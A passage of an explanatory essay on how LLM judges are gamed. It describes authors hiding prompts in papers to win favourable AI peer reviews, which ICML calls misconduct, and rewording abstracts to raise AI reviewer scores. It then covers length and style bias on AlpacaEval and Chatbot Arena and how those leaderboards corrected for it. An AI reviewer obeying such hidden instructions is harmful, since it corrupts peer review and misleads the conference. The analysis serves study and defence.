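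A statement from ICML 2025, reproduced in Willison (2025), calls hiding a prompt to get a favourable review scientific misconduct and compares it to attempted bribery. The statement allows hidden prompts that only detect LLM use. The organizers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid such prompts in papers. One researcher objected in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* that this puts too much blame on reviewers for the wider problems of peer review.

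This evidence doesn't show how many authors hide instructions in their papers. ICML's figures concern reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations looked for AI-written reviews and invented references among 19,525 submissions, but its account of the 2026 review process (ICLR (2026)) gives no count of hidden instructions. The conferences have the original files, so they could search them for hidden text and compare the ratings of papers with and without it. That comparison could mislead, because authors who cheat may also write weaker papers.

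Authors can also influence an LLM reviewer in less visible ways. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that rewording an abstract without changing its meaning can raise the scores AI reviewers give. It also reports that AI reviewers differ greatly in how easily hidden instructions sway them. Rewording is much harder for a conference to ban than hidden white text. If authors switched to rewording, counts of hidden text would fall while the manipulation continued.

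### Length and style on leaderboards

Leaderboards offer a clearer case of a known bias and a deliberate correction. On AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. By 2024 the judge was well known to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one GPT-4 model's win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones.

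To correct for this, they kept the same judge but changed how win rates were calculated. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between answers, then computed what each win rate would be if that difference were zero. The same two sets of answers now scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

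AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline, so a model's win rate does not depend on how many others write long answers. Even if every model had padded its answers, the raw payoff from padding would have stayed the same. The payoff fell because people noticed the judge's bias toward long answers and changed the scoring.

Human voters had similar tastes. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a correction for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. Some small models, including GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Models compete directly with each other on this leaderboard, so the earlier pairwise calculation applies. Before the correction, a style could become so common that it gave no model a lead, but a model that dropped it could still lose ground.

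Both corrections work only on features that somebody has thought to measure. A style correction would adjust for the headings and bold text in Su's accidental takeover, for example, but the invented background would pass as content. Both can also take credit away from an answer that is longer because it is more complete.
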